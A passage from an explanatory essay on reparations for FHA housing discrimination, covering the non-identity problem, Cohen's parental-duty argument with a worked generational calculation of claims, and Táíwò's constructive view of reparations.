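Sher and Boxill also point to a way around the non-identity problem. The government wronged the couple in 1940 and owed them compensation. It had not paid them even after their daughter was born in 1945, and this made her childhood poorer. She can compare her life with one in which the government paid her parents in 1946. She exists in both, so she has a claim of her own. If the government still hasn't paid her by the time she has a son, he acquires a claim in the same way.

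This argument has a gap, because failing to pay someone does not normally wrong everyone who would have benefited from the payment. If an employer withholds a worker's wages, the worker's favourite restaurant loses business but has no right to compensation. In 2009 the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen proposed filling the gap with parents' duties to their children. Children have a right to their parents' support, and anyone who withholds what the parents are owed interferes with that right.

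A simple calculation, which is not Cohen's, shows how such claims change over generations. Suppose the government owed the couple $10,000, they would have spent half of it on their daughter, and that half would have tripled in value by the time she had a child. Her claim is then 10,000 × 0.5 × 3 = $15,000, and her son's, calculated the same way, is $22,500. If the money would have grown by only 50% in each generation, the claims would be $7,500 and about $5,600. In general, each claim is the previous one multiplied by pg, where p is the share that parents would have passed on to the child and g is the factor by which that share would have grown over a generation. Claims shrink if pg is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

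The argument solves the non-identity problem by replacing one long counterfactual with a series of shorter ones, each starting after the claimant's conception. The shorter comparisons are easier to assess, but small errors in p or g accumulate. We also still need to know what the government owed the original couple, which depends on what a neutral FHA would have done for them.

Cohen's emphasis on duties makes p somewhat less speculative. We can ask what parents owed their daughter, such as decent housing and schooling, rather than what they would have chosen to give her. But if her parents gave her everything they owed her despite the government's failure to pay, it is harder to say that the failure violated her rights, even if she would have inherited more had it paid.

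### Reparations as building something new

In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that reparations should build a just global system rather than restore a lost position. Slavery and colonialism created the current system, which still passes advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. Táíwò wants the people and institutions that inherited the advantages to bear more of the burden of replacing it. Climate policy is a large part of the project because climate change threatens to add to the existing disadvantages.

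This approach doesn't depend on what claimants would have had, or on whether they would have been born. But people still have to agree on what a just system would look like, and a fair city could take several forms. They also have to predict which policies would lead to that system. If a government gave Black families $20,000 each towards a house, for example, sellers might raise their prices. A government can at least test such predictions by trying a policy in a few cities first, which nobody can do with the housing market of 1940.

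History matters again in deciding who should pay and whom to help first. Suppose two families can't afford a down payment, one because the FHA excluded their grandparents and the other because a business failed. A forward-looking programme could help both. But to explain why the federal government has a special responsibility to the first family, we must claim that its rule helped make them poorer, which implies that they, or at least their grandparents, would have been better off without it. This claim doesn't depend on how much better off they would have been, as a claim for $40,000 would.
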